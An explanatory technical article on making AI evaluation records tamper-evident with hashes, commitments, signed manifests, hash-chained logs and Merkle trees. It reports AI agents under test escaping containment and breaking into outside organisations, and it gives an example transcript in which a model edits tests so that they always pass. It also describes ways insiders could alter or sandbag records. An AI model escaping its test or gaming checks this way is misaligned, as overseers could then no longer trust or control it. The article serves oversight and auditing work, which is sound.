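# Cryptographic Hashing, Commitments and Trusted Timestamps for Tamper-Evident AI Evaluation Records

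## What an evaluation record contains and what cryptography can show about it

AI developers test what their models can do, for instance whether a model can break into a computer network or finish a day's programming unaided. The files from these tests make up the evaluation record, which contains identifiers of the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), the code and the tasks, along with the settings, step-by-step transcripts and scores. A record is tamper-evident if a later change to it leaves a discrepancy that a checker can find. This is weaker than being tamper-proof, since someone can still change the record. The main cryptographic tools, such as hashes, commitments and timestamps, existed long before modern AI, but applying them to AI test records is recent.

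A developer might report an evaluation result in March and be asked for the files behind it in November by a regulator, an auditor or a court. The recipient cannot tell from the files alone whether they are the ones from March. File dates don't help, because anyone who controls the computer can reset them.

The European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the EU's AI Act, is asking OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, after AI agents under test at both companies got out of their test environments in the summer of 2026. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and Anthropic's broke into three other organisations. Both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to a report that Constantin (2026) summarises in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. On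 6 December the Commission was still assessing the replies. Stanciuc (2026), citing Bloomberg, wrote in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that formal investigations could open that month or in January. The Act exempts research, so it is unclear whether it covers models that escape during a test. Euronews raised this doubt early on in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since 10 August, sets out how the Commission evaluates models and runs proceedings that may end in a fine.

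The Hugging Face case also shows that a developer may not know it needs a record until days after a test. Hugging Face had contained the intrusion five days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing, according to *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (Taylor, 2026). Any logs of that part of the test were therefore at least five days old when OpenAI learned that they were evidence. Because a developer cannot predict which tests will matter, it has to routinely fix the contents of every test's files when the test is run.

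### The contents of a record

In a hypothetical test, a developer gives a model 256 tasks and lets it attempt each one four times. This produces 1,024 attempts, each with its own transcript. The model's weights take up one terabyte. The developer publishes one score, the share of attempts that succeeded.

A harness is the software that gives a model its tasks and tools, runs it, and usually writes the log. Inspect, from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), is one harness in public use. UK AISI's *inspect_ai.log*, the reference page for the log format, lists what Inspect records for each run, and the table compares that with what a full record would need.

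| Part of the record | In the 256-task example | What an Inspect log holds |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | One terabyte of numbers | The model's name |
| Harness and other code | The exact version that ran | An identifier of the code version, a flag for unsaved changes to it, the versions of installed packages |
| Tasks | 256 sets of instructions, files and reference answers | The dataset's name and location, task identifiers, each task's input and target answer |
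| Settings | Four attempts per task, limits on time and length | Generation settings, number of attempts, limits on time, messages, tokens and cost |
| Transcripts | 1,024 | Messages, model outputs, events, errors and retries, start and end times |
| Scores | 1,024 individual scores and the published one | Both levels, with a history of edits |

The entry for weights is the least informative because it gives only a name, and a developer can change the weights behind that name from one week to the next. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (Balan, Learney and Wood, 2025) notes that customers who use a commercial model over the internet likewise cannot check which version answers them. The code entry is also incomplete if the flag for unsaved changes is on, because the version identifier then does not identify exactly which code ran. By default, Inspect keeps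 the raw requests and responses exchanged with a model only for the first few calls and for calls that failed, as UK AISI's *Log Files* explains. A fuller record would add the missing files, or at least a manifest, which lists every file and setting with its hash.

Little of this reaches the public. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined about 102,000 reported results covering 5,816 models. In 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, at least one of the minimal details needed to reproduce the result was missing. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had published anything, so outsiders usually have no second figure to compare. Where several organisations had reported the same measurement, their figures differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in about half the cases. A mismatch between two published scores is therefore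 poor evidence that someone altered one of them, and a serious check requires the underlying files.

### Who could change it, and when

Many changes to a record are legitimate. Inspect has a function for editing scores after a run, and UK AISI's documentation gives the example of correcting a score after someone finds a bug in the automated grader. The function keeps the old value and stores the editor's name and reason beside the new one. Operators can also change a run's limits during the run, or rebuild the log of a crashed run and overwrite the original file with the result. Software faults also remove material accidentally. UK AISI's published list of Inspect fixes includes one for a bug that dropped some events and another for a bug that let an agent's commands bypass transcript recording.

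The features that make Inspect logs easy to correct also make them easy to falsify. By default, Inspect writes its logs to an ordinary folder on the user's machine, and the documentation shows how to load a log, edit it and save it to the same place. The edit history is stored in the same file as the scores, so a person who edits the file directly, without using Inspect's editing function, can rewrite both. Other formats are no stricter. *The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)* (2026), which proposes a common format for testing AI agents, states that its current release produces unsigned files "that any party in the chain could edit", with hashes and signatures planned for later.

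The people with access to the record include the engineer who ran the test, system administrators, the company that stores the files and anyone who breaks in. The model under test also has access if its tools can reach the log folder. Before publication, someone may want to raise a disappointing score, or to lower a score on a dangerous skill because a high result would oblige the developer to add costly safeguards. After an incident, someone may want to remove warning signs from the record. Sending a hash of the record outside the organization on the day of the test guards much better against changes made after an incident than against changes made before publication.

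### Hashes, signatures and commitments

A hash function, written H, turns a file of any practical size into a short value of fixed length, called the hash. The widely used function SHA-256 returns 256 bits whether the input is a one-line score or a terabyte of weights. The same input always gives the same hash, and changing a single bit gives a hash that looks unrelated. *Modelstamp* (2026) proposes using hashes to check model files before a computer loads them. Someone computes d = H(A) from the original file A and keeps d. Later, a checker receives a file A′, computes d′ = H(A′) and compares it with d. If d′ differs from d, the files differ.

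The reverse inference, from equal hashes to equal files, depends on three security properties:

- Preimage resistance: given only a hash, no one can in practice find an input that produces it.
- Second-preimage resistance: given a file, no one can in practice find a different file with the same hash.
- Collision resistance: no one can in practice find any two different files with the same hash, even with a free choice of both.

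Once a transcript's hash is published, second-preimage resistance stops anyone from altering the transcript without changing the hash. But a developer could try to prepare two versions with the same hash before publishing it, one flattering and one not, and later hand over whichever suits them. Only collision resistance prevents this, so it is the most important property when the party under scrutiny also writes the files.

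SHA-256 must have collisions, as Balan and colleagues note, because there are 2²⁵⁷ inputs of 257 bits and only 2²⁵⁶ possible hashes. The record is protected because finding a collision takes so much computation. Hitting a given hash by trial and error takes about 2²⁵⁶ attempts. Finding any two inputs with the same hash takes fewer attempts, because q hashes form about q²/2 pairs and each pair matches with probability 2⁻²⁵⁶, so a match becomes likely once q is near 2¹²⁸. A machine that computed a billion billion hashes a second would still need about ten trillion years to reach that number. No one has proved that a faster method is impossible. Confidence in SHA-256 comes from years of failed attacks, and researchers eventually found collisions for two older functions, MD5 and SHA-1.

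A matching hash does not show who made the file or who recorded the hash. *Modelstamp* points out that if an attacker can replace both, the new pair will match too. A digital signature helps because the signer uses a private key to compute a value from a message, and anyone can check that value with the signer's published public key. According to Balan and colleagues, the usual security requirement is that an attacker who has seen many signed messages still cannot produce a valid signature on a new one. This protects the developer's record against outsiders, but it does little to stop the developer from signing one version in March and a different one in November with the same key.

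A commitment fixes data without revealing them. The developer publishes a value now and later opens the commitment, that is, discloses the data so that others can recompute the value. Balan and colleagues give the two properties it needs. It must be hiding, so that the published value reveals nothing about the data, and binding, so that the developer cannot open it to anything else. The simplest construction uses a hash:

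c = H(salt || data)

Here || means joining end to end, and the salt is a secret random value, typically 256 bits long. The salt is necessary because some results are easy to guess. In the 256-task test, the number of successful attempts lies between 0 and 1,024, so if the developer published the plain hash of that number, anyone could hash all 1,025 possibilities in a fraction of a second and see which one matched. If the hash includes a 256-bit salt, they must also guess that, out of 2²⁵⁶ possible values. Binding follows from collision resistance, since two different openings of the same c would be two inputs with the same hash. This holds only if the salt has a fixed length; otherwise the developer could move the boundary between salt and data and pass off the end of the salt as the start of the data. Hiding requires slightly more of H than preimage resistance, because the output must look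 random to anyone who lacks the salt.

Two heavier tools build on these. A zero-knowledge proof lets a checker verify that a statement about hidden data is true without learning anything else about the data. A developer could in principle use one to prove that the weights matching a published commitment produced a given answer, without revealing the weights.

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an isolated area of a processor that can prove which software it loaded. The proof, called an attestation, is a hardware-signed statement that identifies the software and data by their hashes. In the scheme of *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), a checker compares the attestation with a list of the approved model, prompt and scoring rules.

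### Four questions about a record

A regulator who holds the developer's folder and a hash from March wants to know four things:

1. Integrity: has the record stayed the same since someone fixed it?
2. Date: did it exist by a certain time?
3. Truth: were the entries accurate when the harness or a person wrote them?
4. Completeness: does it contain everything that it should?

Hashes and timestamps directly address only integrity and date. To check integrity, the regulator recomputes the hashes and compares them with a reference copy, which works only if the developer could not have replaced that copy. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026), which proposes storing hashes of AI agents' logs on a blockchain, observes that a log inside the operator's own systems may show signs of tampering but still requires trust in the operator. The remedy is an anchor, a copy of the latest hash held by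 a party that the log's keeper does not control. To establish the date, a third party can issue a timestamp token, a signed statement that a given hash existed at a given time. The paper calls the result an "existence and integrity proof" and describes the claim as intentionally limited.

Hashes and timestamps cannot reveal changes made before the files were hashed. Suppose the developer in the example finishes the run on 1 March, rewrites forty of the 1,024 transcripts during the following week, and hashes and timestamps the folder on 8 March. In November every hash matches and the token is genuine, but forty transcripts are false. The hashes and token do not even show that a test took place. *MemStrata* (2026), a paper that reports scores on tests of long-term memory in AI systems, acknowledges that even with its hashed and signed files, a malicious reporter could still invent a run, use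 answers known in advance, or select favourable outcomes outside the harness.

Hashes can only partly show that a record is complete. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) requires a signature on each entry and a hash chain or Merkle tree that links all the entries. Anyone who holds a later entry, or a copy of the chain's latest hash, can then detect that someone has removed or reordered earlier ones. This protects only entries that were logged. If the developer ran all 1,024 attempts five times and logged only the best run, the chain would have no gap. *MemStrata* asks outside parties who report results to publish all failures, along with the manifest, the model's identity and every request and response. A reader still has to trust that the list of failures is complete, and the paper leaves independent runs in a separately controlled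 environment to future work.

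## Fixing weights, harness code and tests with hashes

A hash fixes one file, but the score from the hypothetical 256-task test depends on thousands of files, including the weights, the harness, the tasks and the settings. If the developer published a separate hash for each file, a checker could not tell whether the list was complete or whether the files belonged together. Software distributors have long handled this problem with signed manifests, and since 2025 AI developers have had a common format for signing a model's files the same way.

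### Making a manifest

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, published that format, OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), in June 2025. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) explains that the signature file is stored alongside the model and doesn't change the model's own files. The signature file contains the hash of every file and a digital signature covering the whole list.

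The reference software is model-signing, a free package from Sigstore, an open-source project that builds signing tools. Its newest version as of mid-2026, 1.1.1, came out in October 2025 (Sigstore, *model-signing 1.1.1*, 2025). The package relies on a general signing library that Sigstore updated to version 4.2.0 in January 2026 (Sigstore, 2026).

Suppose that the one terabyte of weights comes as 50 files of 20 GB each. That is about the size that the model host Hugging Face recommends, according to Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025). The signer then proceeds as follows:

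1. Split each file into shards, which are pieces of a fixed size. This step is optional. Sigstore's *Releases* gives the default size as 1 GB, which here makes 1,000 shards.
2. Hash each shard: hᵢ = H(shardᵢ).
3. Write the file names, shard positions and hashes into one list, in a fixed order and a fixed encoding. Call the resulting text M.
4. Hash the list: R = H(M). This root hash is 32 bytes long and identifies the whole model.
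5. Sign M with a private key.

The list takes up a few hundred kilobytes. Two different sets of files could have the same R only if two different lists or two different shards had the same hash, which would be a SHA-256 collision.

Step 3 causes more trouble in practice than the cryptography does. Computers list the files in a folder in different orders, and a settings file with a temperature of 1 and a limit of 4,000 tokens gets a new hash if the two lines swap places or if 1 becomes 1.0. An honest record would then fail its check. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from an industry coalition on AI security, therefore has the signer put the manifest into a canonical form, a single agreed way of writing it, before signing. In *Utility-Aware Data Pricing*, Xu, Luo and colleagues (2026) commit to the parameters of a small model after sorting the entries and rounding each weight to eight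 decimal places, so that tiny arithmetic differences do not change the hash. But two models whose weights differ only beyond the eighth decimal place can then share a commitment.

A checker verifies the signature, hashes the files again and compares every result with the list. In Red Hat's test with a small IBM model, deleting the configuration file made verification fail with a signature mismatch. Signing each file separately would not protect the set as a whole because, as Red Hat points out, users could mix and match signed files. A folder could combine March's weights with May's tokenizer (the component that turns text into the numbers a model reads), and every signature would still be valid.

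Sigstore's default signing method avoids long-lived private keys, which thieves can steal. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes how the signer proves an identity, for example with a Google or GitHub account, and receives a certificate that lasts just long enough to sign one model. The signature and certificate go into a public append-only log, which a company can check for signatures an insider made in its name. Sigstore has since rebuilt this log to make it cheaper to run. A developer can also use its own keys or run a private copy of the whole system. A private log may suit a company that tests unreleased models, but it is not an anchor because the company controls it.

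NVIDIA has included an OMS signature with every model it has published in its NGC Catalog since March 2025, according to CoSAI. Such a signature may not cover every file, because Sigstore's *model_signing* package lets the signer exclude any file from the manifest and skips Git's own files by default. Since version 1.1.0, the signature has recorded which files the signer excluded. That version also added an option to ignore files that are in the folder but not in the manifest, so a checker who turns it on will not notice an added file. Version 1.0.1 fixed a worse fault, in which the command-line tool reported success after a failed check. A checker's report should therefore name the version and options used.

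### What hashing costs

At 2 GB a second, hashing one terabyte takes 500 seconds, or a little over eight minutes. Extra processor cores cannot speed up the SHA-256 hashing of a single file, because each step depends on the result of the one before, but they can hash different shards at the same time. Eight cores at 2 GB a second each would finish in about 63 seconds if the storage could deliver 16 GB a second.

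An early version of Sigstore's guide gives times for signing a 14 GB model, measured once on each of two machines. The table scales those times linearly to one terabyte.

| Machine and method | 14 GB, measured | One terabyte, estimated |
|---|---|---|
| 48 virtual cores, no parallel shards | 12.2 seconds | 15 minutes |
| 48 virtual cores, parallel 1 GB shards | 2.1 seconds | 2.5 minutes |
| 2 virtual cores, either method | About 2 minutes | 2.5 hours |

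Any company that can run a one-terabyte model has machines closer to the first kind. The larger burden is having to repeat the hash, because a hash from Monday does not show which file a server loaded on Thursday. CoSAI advises signing a model as early as possible and checking it again just before loading. Signing early matters because an insider could alter the model between the end of training and publication. For a test, the check adds a few minutes each time the model starts, which is little time compared with running 1,024 long attempts.

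### What else belongs in the manifest

An input belongs in the manifest if changing it could change a score. By this standard the weights are only one entry among many.

| Input | What to fix | What could change unnoticed without it |
|---|---|---|
| Harness | The commit (the identifier of a saved code version) and any unsaved changes | A new retry rule gives failed attempts a second chance |
| Container image (the packaged operating system and programs) | The image's hash | A label such as "latest" points to a different image the next day |
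| Dependencies | The exact version and hash of every package | An update alters how the harness reads the model's answers |
| System prompt | The full text, after the harness has filled in any blanks | An added line makes the model stop early |
| Sampling settings | Temperature, reasoning effort, random seed | A lower effort setting reduces the score |
| Token budget | Limits on tokens, time and attempts | A tighter limit cuts off long solutions |
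| Tool definitions | The descriptions that the model sees, and the code behind them | A search tool returns fewer results |
| Tasks | Instructions, files and reference answers | Someone removes the hardest tasks |
| Grading code | The scripts and pass thresholds | Partial solutions start to count as successes |
| Grader model | Its weights and its prompt | A more lenient grader raises the score |

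A Git commit identifier is a hash, but Git uses SHA-1 by default, and people have found collisions for SHA-1. Hashing the source files again with SHA-256 takes seconds and avoids this weakness.

Maruseac and colleagues say that one OMS signature can cover configuration files and datasets as well as weights. Settings are harder to cover because many exist only as options that an engineer typed when starting the run. The format reserves a place for extra fields, but support for them was still to come when the specification appeared. The simplest solution is to write every setting to a file and put it in the folder before hashing. Readers also need to see the values. A hash of the token budget only lets them confirm a number they already have, and they need that number to interpret the score.

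Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published in April 2026, traces a month of complaints to three changes in the software around its models. The company had lowered the default reasoning effort of Claude Code, its programming tool, from high to medium. A bug in another update repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning from some sessions. A new line in the system prompt told the model to keep its text between tool calls to 25 words or fewer. Anthropic had seen no decline in several weeks of testing the prompt change, but in a broader set of evaluations run later, two models scored 3% lower on one evaluation. The layer that runs the models was unaffected, so a manifest covering only the weights would have stayed the same throughout.

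### A manifest published before the test

A manifest constrains the developer most if it is published before the first attempt. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (April 2026) describes such a scheme for a funding agency that uses a language model to help score applications. The agency wants to keep its scoring rules secret so that applicants can't tailor their writing to the model, but applicants want assurance that the agency did not change the rules partway through.

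When the agency adopts its policy, it signs a reference manifest containing the hashes of the approved model, scoring rules, prompt template and runtime (the software that runs the model), and stores the manifest in a public log. An auditor can later check an evaluation against this manifest to see whether the agency has quietly substituted another model or set of rules.

The agency also hashes each application twice. The first hash covers the file as the applicant sent it. The second covers the file after a program has removed hidden text and metadata, which could contain instructions to the model. An auditor can use the first hash to confirm that the agency started from the right file, and then check whether the cleaning removed anything it should have kept.

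A developer could do much the same with the 256 tasks. If it publishes R before the first attempt, dropping thirty hard tasks or loosening the grading code after seeing the results would cause a mismatch. Two hashes per task would be useful here too, one for the task as its author wrote it and one for the full prompt that the harness sent. After the run, the developer can sign a further statement that links the score to R. CoSAI includes test scores among the claims a signer can make about a model. Under its approach, readers decide whether to trust the signer, and if the claim turns out to be false, the signature shows who made it.

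The grant paper acknowledges that bad scoring rules remain bad when an agency applies them consistently, and that an agency has a conflict of interest if it maintains its own reference manifest. It favors having a regulator, a standards body or a consortium hold the manifest. The list of hashes does not expressly include sampling settings. The hardware's launch measurement also covers "security-critical configuration", but it is unclear whether that includes temperature. If it does not, someone could alter the scores by changing the temperature without changing any of the four hashes.

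### Inputs that escape the measurement

An audit of WhatsApp's Private Inference feature shows how serious such a gap can be. The feature uses an AI model to summarise users' messages inside a TEE, so that Meta, WhatsApp's owner, cannot read them. Before a phone sends anything, it checks a hash of the TEE's software, known as the measurement. The security firm Trail of Bits audited the system before launch and describes its findings in *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference*.

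The system took the measurement before loading some configuration files. These files contained environment variables, which are named settings that programs read when they start. One of them, LD_PRELOAD, makes a program load extra code before anything else. A malicious insider at Meta could have pointed it at code that copied every message to an outside server. The phone would still have received the correct measurement, because the approved software was present alongside the insider's code.

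Trail of Bits found that the measurement also left out the tables that describe the hardware to the operating system. Whoever controlled the host machine could have listed fake devices in these tables, and the operating system would have given those devices access to protected memory.

Meta still loads the environment variables after the measurement, but the system now accepts only a small set of characters in them and checks for dangerous variables such as LD_PRELOAD. Meta also wrote new start-up software that verifies the hardware tables, so that tampering with them changes the measurement. Trail of Bits concludes that developers must either measure each piece of data or treat it as potentially hostile. It reported 28 issues, eight of them of high severity. Before launch, Meta fully resolved 16, partly resolved four and chose to leave eight minor ones unresolved.

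An ordinary harness can have the same weakness without any special hardware. Many programs read the address of the model server from an environment variable. If the manifest covers the harness code but not that variable, an engineer can send all 1,024 attempts to a weaker model and every hash will still match. This would be an easy way to produce a low score on a dangerous skill. Meta's two remedies apply here too. The harness can start with only the environment variables in the manifest, and it can reject any server address not on a fixed list.

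Two smaller findings from the audit also apply to evaluation records. WhatsApp's system relied on the firmware to report which security updates it had, when it should have checked a certificate from the chip maker, AMD. Copying the model name from a server's reply into the manifest as a verified fact is a similar mistake. The audit also found that outsiders could not yet fully rebuild the system's software image from its source code. Until they can, a matching image hash shows only that the image hasn't changed, and they still have to trust the developer's description of its contents.

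### Identical bytes and identical behaviour

Comparing hashes shows whether two files contain the same bytes. A regulator usually wants to know whether two models behave the same way, which a hash comparison can't always show.

Different files can hold practically the same model. If a developer converts the weights to another file format or merges 50 files into 10, the hashes change even though the numbers stay the same. Hashing each tensor (a block of numbers that forms one part of the model) would avoid this. Sigstore's documentation mentions the idea, but the package supports only files and shards.

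Quantising changes the weights themselves by storing each one with fewer bits, so the model needs less memory and costs less to run. Going from 16 bits to 8 would shrink the one-terabyte model to about 500 GB. The model's behaviour usually changes little on average, but it can change more on a particular kind of task. A developer might well test the full model and then sell access to the quantised one. The two hashes would differ, but the mismatch wouldn't show whether the developer had sold access to a quantised copy or an unrelated model.

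CoSAI proposes signing each converted or retrained version and linking the new signature to that of the version it came from. The conversion step also needs protection. Sharif lists "quantization poisoning" among the threats that signatures should address, in a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes internet standards. If the conversion always produces the same output from the same input, an auditor with access to the original weights can repeat it and compare hashes. Otherwise, the best evidence comes from running a sample of the tests on both versions.

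The reverse case, in which the weights stay the same and the behaviour changes, is harder to notice. When users complained in April 2024 that Claude 3 had got worse, Jason Clinton of Anthropic replied that the model file never changed and that every server ran the same software. Willison (2024) preserved the comment. In the late summer of 2025, users complained again, and this time they were right. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) summarises the company's explanation:

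- A routing error affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in the worst hour, on 31 August.
- Wrongly configured servers corrupted some output from Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 between 25 and 28 August, and from Sonnet 4 until 2 September.
- A bug in a compiler, which translates the model's calculations into instructions for a chip, affected Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

Anthropic attributed the problems entirely to infrastructure. Its incident page, *Model output quality* (2025), dates one of the Sonnet 4 bugs from 5 August to 4 September. Checking a hash of the weights would not have revealed the bug during that month. If a developer had sent 1,024 single-request attempts through the service in the worst hour, about 164 would have been affected.

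A manifest should therefore also cover the serving software, its configuration and the type of chip. Anthropic runs Claude on chips from Amazon, NVIDIA and Google, and the compiler bug affected only Google's. Once engineers had found the bugs, hashes of the serving software would have shown which earlier results came from a faulty version, though they would not have revealed the bugs themselves. To catch a fault during a test, the developer can run a fixed set of questions before, during and after the test and compare the success rates. The comparison has to allow for random variation, since most models do not answer the same question identically every time.

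### Inputs with no hash to record

The developer does not control every input. If the tasks let a model browse the web, pages may change between attempts, and nobody can hash a whole website. The developer can save and hash every page the model received. This fixes the record of what the model saw, but a later run may visit a page that nobody saved. A frozen copy of selected sites makes the test repeatable, but it limits the model to a smaller, older version of the web, so it is unsuitable for testing whether a model can find current information.

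The other common case is a model that the developer reaches only through another company's interface, as is often true of graders. The developer knows the model's name and has the requests and responses, but it never sees the weights, and the 2025 bugs show that output can get worse for weeks under an unchanged name. A fault that began halfway through scoring the 1,024 transcripts would not appear in the manifest. The developer can partly address this by saving every exchange with the grader, having it score the same sample of transcripts at the start and at the end, or choosing a grader whose weights it can download and hash. The provider could also help by supplying an attestation of what it ran.

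Human graders pose a similar problem, because the developer can hash their written instructions but not their judgement. The manifest should list each such input, marked as not fixed, with its address or name and the dates of use. Otherwise a checker who finds that every hash matches may assume that the manifest covers everything that affected the score.

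## Hash-chained and Merkle-tree logs

A manifest suits files that exist before a test starts. Transcripts grow while the test runs, and if the developer hashes them only at the end, anyone with access has hours or days to rewrite the early steps. A harness can eliminate most of this window by hashing each new entry immediately, together with the previous hash, so that each hash depends on all earlier entries.

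### Hash chains

A hash chain starts from a fixed value h₀, often 32 zero bytes. For each entry eᵢ, the harness computes

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ || eᵢ)

and stores the result next to the entry.

Suppose that a transcript from one of the programming tasks has three entries:

- e₁: the model runs the tests, and three of them fail.
- e₂: the model edits the tests so that they always pass.
- e₃: the model runs the tests again, and all of them pass.

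Someone who wants the success to look genuine has to get rid of e₂. A checker starts from h₀, recomputes each hash and compares it with the stored one. The table shows what happens at the second entry.

| Change to the log | Checker computes | Stored hash |
|---|---|---|
| Edit e₂ | Hash of h₁ and the edited e₂ | h₂, the hash of h₁ and the original e₂ |
| Delete e₂ and its hash | Hash of h₁ and e₃ | h₃, the hash of h₂ and e₃ |
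| Swap e₂ and e₃, along with their hashes | Hash of h₁ and e₃ | h₃, the hash of h₂ and e₃ |

The two values differ in every row unless someone has found a SHA-256 collision. If the editor also replaces h₂ to match an edited e₂, the mismatch moves to h₃. It disappears once the editor has replaced every hash up to the end of the log.

### Truncation and rebuilding

Replacing them all is easy, because computing a hash requires no secret. The editor drops e₂, stores H(h₁ || e₃) as the new second hash, and the log passes every check. If the 1,024 transcripts average 1 MB each, one processor core hashing 2 GB a second can rebuild the chain for the whole test in about half a second. Cutting off the end takes even less work, because the log without e₃ and h₃ is still a valid chain of two entries.

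*PerceptFence* (Negi and Beshane, 2026) describes a prototype that filters what an AI assistant can see on a shared screen and keeps a hash-chained log of its decisions. Negi and Beshane acknowledge that the function that checks the chain accepts a log with its end missing, or even an empty log. The documentation of waxseal, a free library for logging the actions of AI agents, warns that anyone with write access can recompute a plain chain. The library has a command that prints the latest hash so that users can store it elsewhere, such as in a remote Git repository.

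Such an outside copy is an anchor. If a regulator holds h₃, neither altered log will match it, because the shortened log ends in h₂ and the rebuilt one ends in a new value. The anchor should also include the number of entries, so the checker can tell how many are missing. An anchor protects only the entries written before it, so a developer who sends one every hour can still rewrite up to an hour of entries. Sending one after each attempt would take little storage, since 1,024 hashes take up 32 KB. The regulator must also be able to show when each anchor arrived, which requires a timestamp.

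### Forward-secure logs

A machine without a network connection can't send anchors. Schneier and Kelsey's *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (1998) describes a scheme for machines that reach a trusted computer only occasionally, such as an electronic wallet that connects to a bank. The scheme adds a secret key to the hash chain and changes the key after every entry. The journal version is *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (1999).

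At the start, the logging machine and the trusted computer share a random key A₀. For entry number j, the logging machine then does the following:

1. It encrypts the entry with a key derived from Aⱼ.
2. It extends the hash chain over the encrypted entry, which gives a new chain value Yⱼ.
3. It computes Zⱼ = MAC(Aⱼ, Yⱼ). A MAC, or message authentication code, is a short tag that only a holder of the key can compute or check.
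4. It derives the next key, Aⱼ₊₁ = H("Increment Hash", Aⱼ).
5. It erases Aⱼ.

If an intruder takes over the machine just after it finishes entry 600, they find the key A₆₀₁ and can forge entries from 601 onwards with correct tags. They cannot recover A₆₀₀, because that would require inverting the hash, so they can delete older entries but cannot forge replacements. Logs with this property are called forward-secure. The trusted computer, which can derive every key from A₀, will detect the deletion when it next receives the log. At the end of the run, the machine writes a closing entry and erases the last key, so an intruder who arrives later cannot shorten the log and close it again.

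Schneier and Kelsey see no need for the scheme when a fast, reliable connection is always available, because the machine can then send each entry straight to the trusted computer. Most harnesses have such a connection. Changing keys is more useful on an isolated test machine, or to protect entries logged during a brief outage.

The scheme is also easy to get wrong. journald, the logging system that almost all modern Linux distributions install by default, has offered a version of it since 2012. It seals entries at regular intervals, using a key that it then destroys. Dörre and Ottenhues, in *Security Analysis of Forward Secure Log Sealing in Journald*, found three flaws that had been there from the start:

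- The verification tool did not check that an old entry had a seal from the right period, so an attacker with the current key could forge entries for any time in the past.
- The tool did not check that the sealed periods followed one another without a gap, so an attacker could cut entries out and resume sealing.
- An attacker could hide particular entries from an administrator who viewed the log through a filter.

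Version 255 of systemd, the software package that includes journald, fixed the first two. OSV's *CVE-2023-31438* (2023), the public record of the truncation flaw, notes that the vendor had reportedly denied that any of the findings was a security vulnerability. The hashes and tags were sound, but the program that checked them had accepted forged logs as genuine for about a decade. An evaluator should therefore test a log checker on deliberately damaged logs before relying on it.

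Even a correct implementation does not stop the log's owner from rewriting it. The scheme depends on the machine erasing each key, and the developer controls the machine. A developer that copies A₀ in March can derive every later key and write a new log in November with a correct tag on each entry. No checker can establish that every copy of a key, including backups, has been erased. Schneier and Kelsey mention, as one application, a computer whose operator might later want to "rewrite history", but this works only if the operator cannot copy the keys while the machine is logging. *Interesting bit of a quote* (Travis H., 2006), a mailing-list post, reproduces a message in which Kelsey states the condition that cryptographic audit logs work only if the logging machine is honest when it writes them.

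MACs have a further drawback in a dispute, because anyone who can check a tag can also forge one. If a regulator holds A₀, a court cannot tell from the tags whether the developer or the regulator wrote a given entry. In the same message, Kelsey credited Jason Holt with a later version that avoids this problem by using digital signatures.

### Merkle trees

Checking a single entry in a plain chain also takes a lot of data. To show that the first transcript belongs under the anchor h₁₀₂₄, the developer has to hand over all 1,023 later transcripts, since each one goes into the next hash. Hashing the entries separately first would reduce this to 1,023 hashes, but the proof would still grow in proportion to the log. Crosby and Wallach's *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009) gives a proof size of up to 800 MB for a log of 80 million events, compared with 3 KB for their own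 tree-based prototype.

A Merkle tree combines hashes in pairs until only one, the root, is left. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (2021), also known as RFC 9162, give these rules:

- Each entry d becomes a leaf with the hash H(0x00 || d), where 0x00 is a single byte with the value 0.
- Each node above the leaves has the hash H(0x01 || left || right), where left and right are the hashes of the two nodes below it.
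- For n entries, the first k go to the left and the rest to the right, where k is the largest power of two smaller than n. The same rule then splits each side.

Seven entries therefore divide into four and three, and the three into two and one. The 1,024 transcripts divide evenly ten times.

The prefixes prevent a simple forgery. Without them, a log with two entries would have the root H(H(d₀) || H(d₁)). A keeper could claim that the log had held only one entry, the 64 bytes H(d₀) || H(d₁), which hash to the same root. With the prefixes, one input to H starts with 0 and the other with 1, so the two logs could share a root only through a collision.

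The splitting rule matters too. Some trees handle an odd number of nodes by pairing the last one with a copy of itself. The logs (a, b, c) and (a, b, c, c) then have the same root, so a log's keeper could claim a fourth attempt that never took place. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (Beshane, 2026) uses such a tree to log the decisions of a program that screens requests to AI models. The software removes the ambiguity by checking each proof against a signed count of the entries. *Verifiable Telemetry Ledgers* (El Khatabi, 2026), a draft specification for sensor logs that no standards body has adopted, follows the RFC and forbids the copying.

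### An inclusion proof for one transcript

Suppose the developer has published the root of the tree over all 1,024 transcripts, and a regulator asks for transcript 300, counting from 0. The developer supplies the transcript and ten hashes, which are called an inclusion proof. The regulator computes the leaf hash H(0x00 || transcript 300), then combines it with the ten hashes one at a time, using the 0x01 prefix and placing each supplied hash on the side shown.

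| Step | Supplied hash covers | Side | Result covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 301 | Right | 300–301 |
| 2 | 302–303 | Right | 300–303 |
| 3 | 296–299 | Left | 296–303 |
| 4 | 288–295 | Left | 288–303 |
| 5 | 304–319 | Right | 288–319 |
| 6 | 256–287 | Left | 256–319 |
| 7 | 320–383 | Right | 256–383 |
| 8 | 384–511 | Right | 256–511 |
| 9 | 0–255 | Left | 0–511 |
| 10 | 512–1,023 | Right | 0–1,023 |

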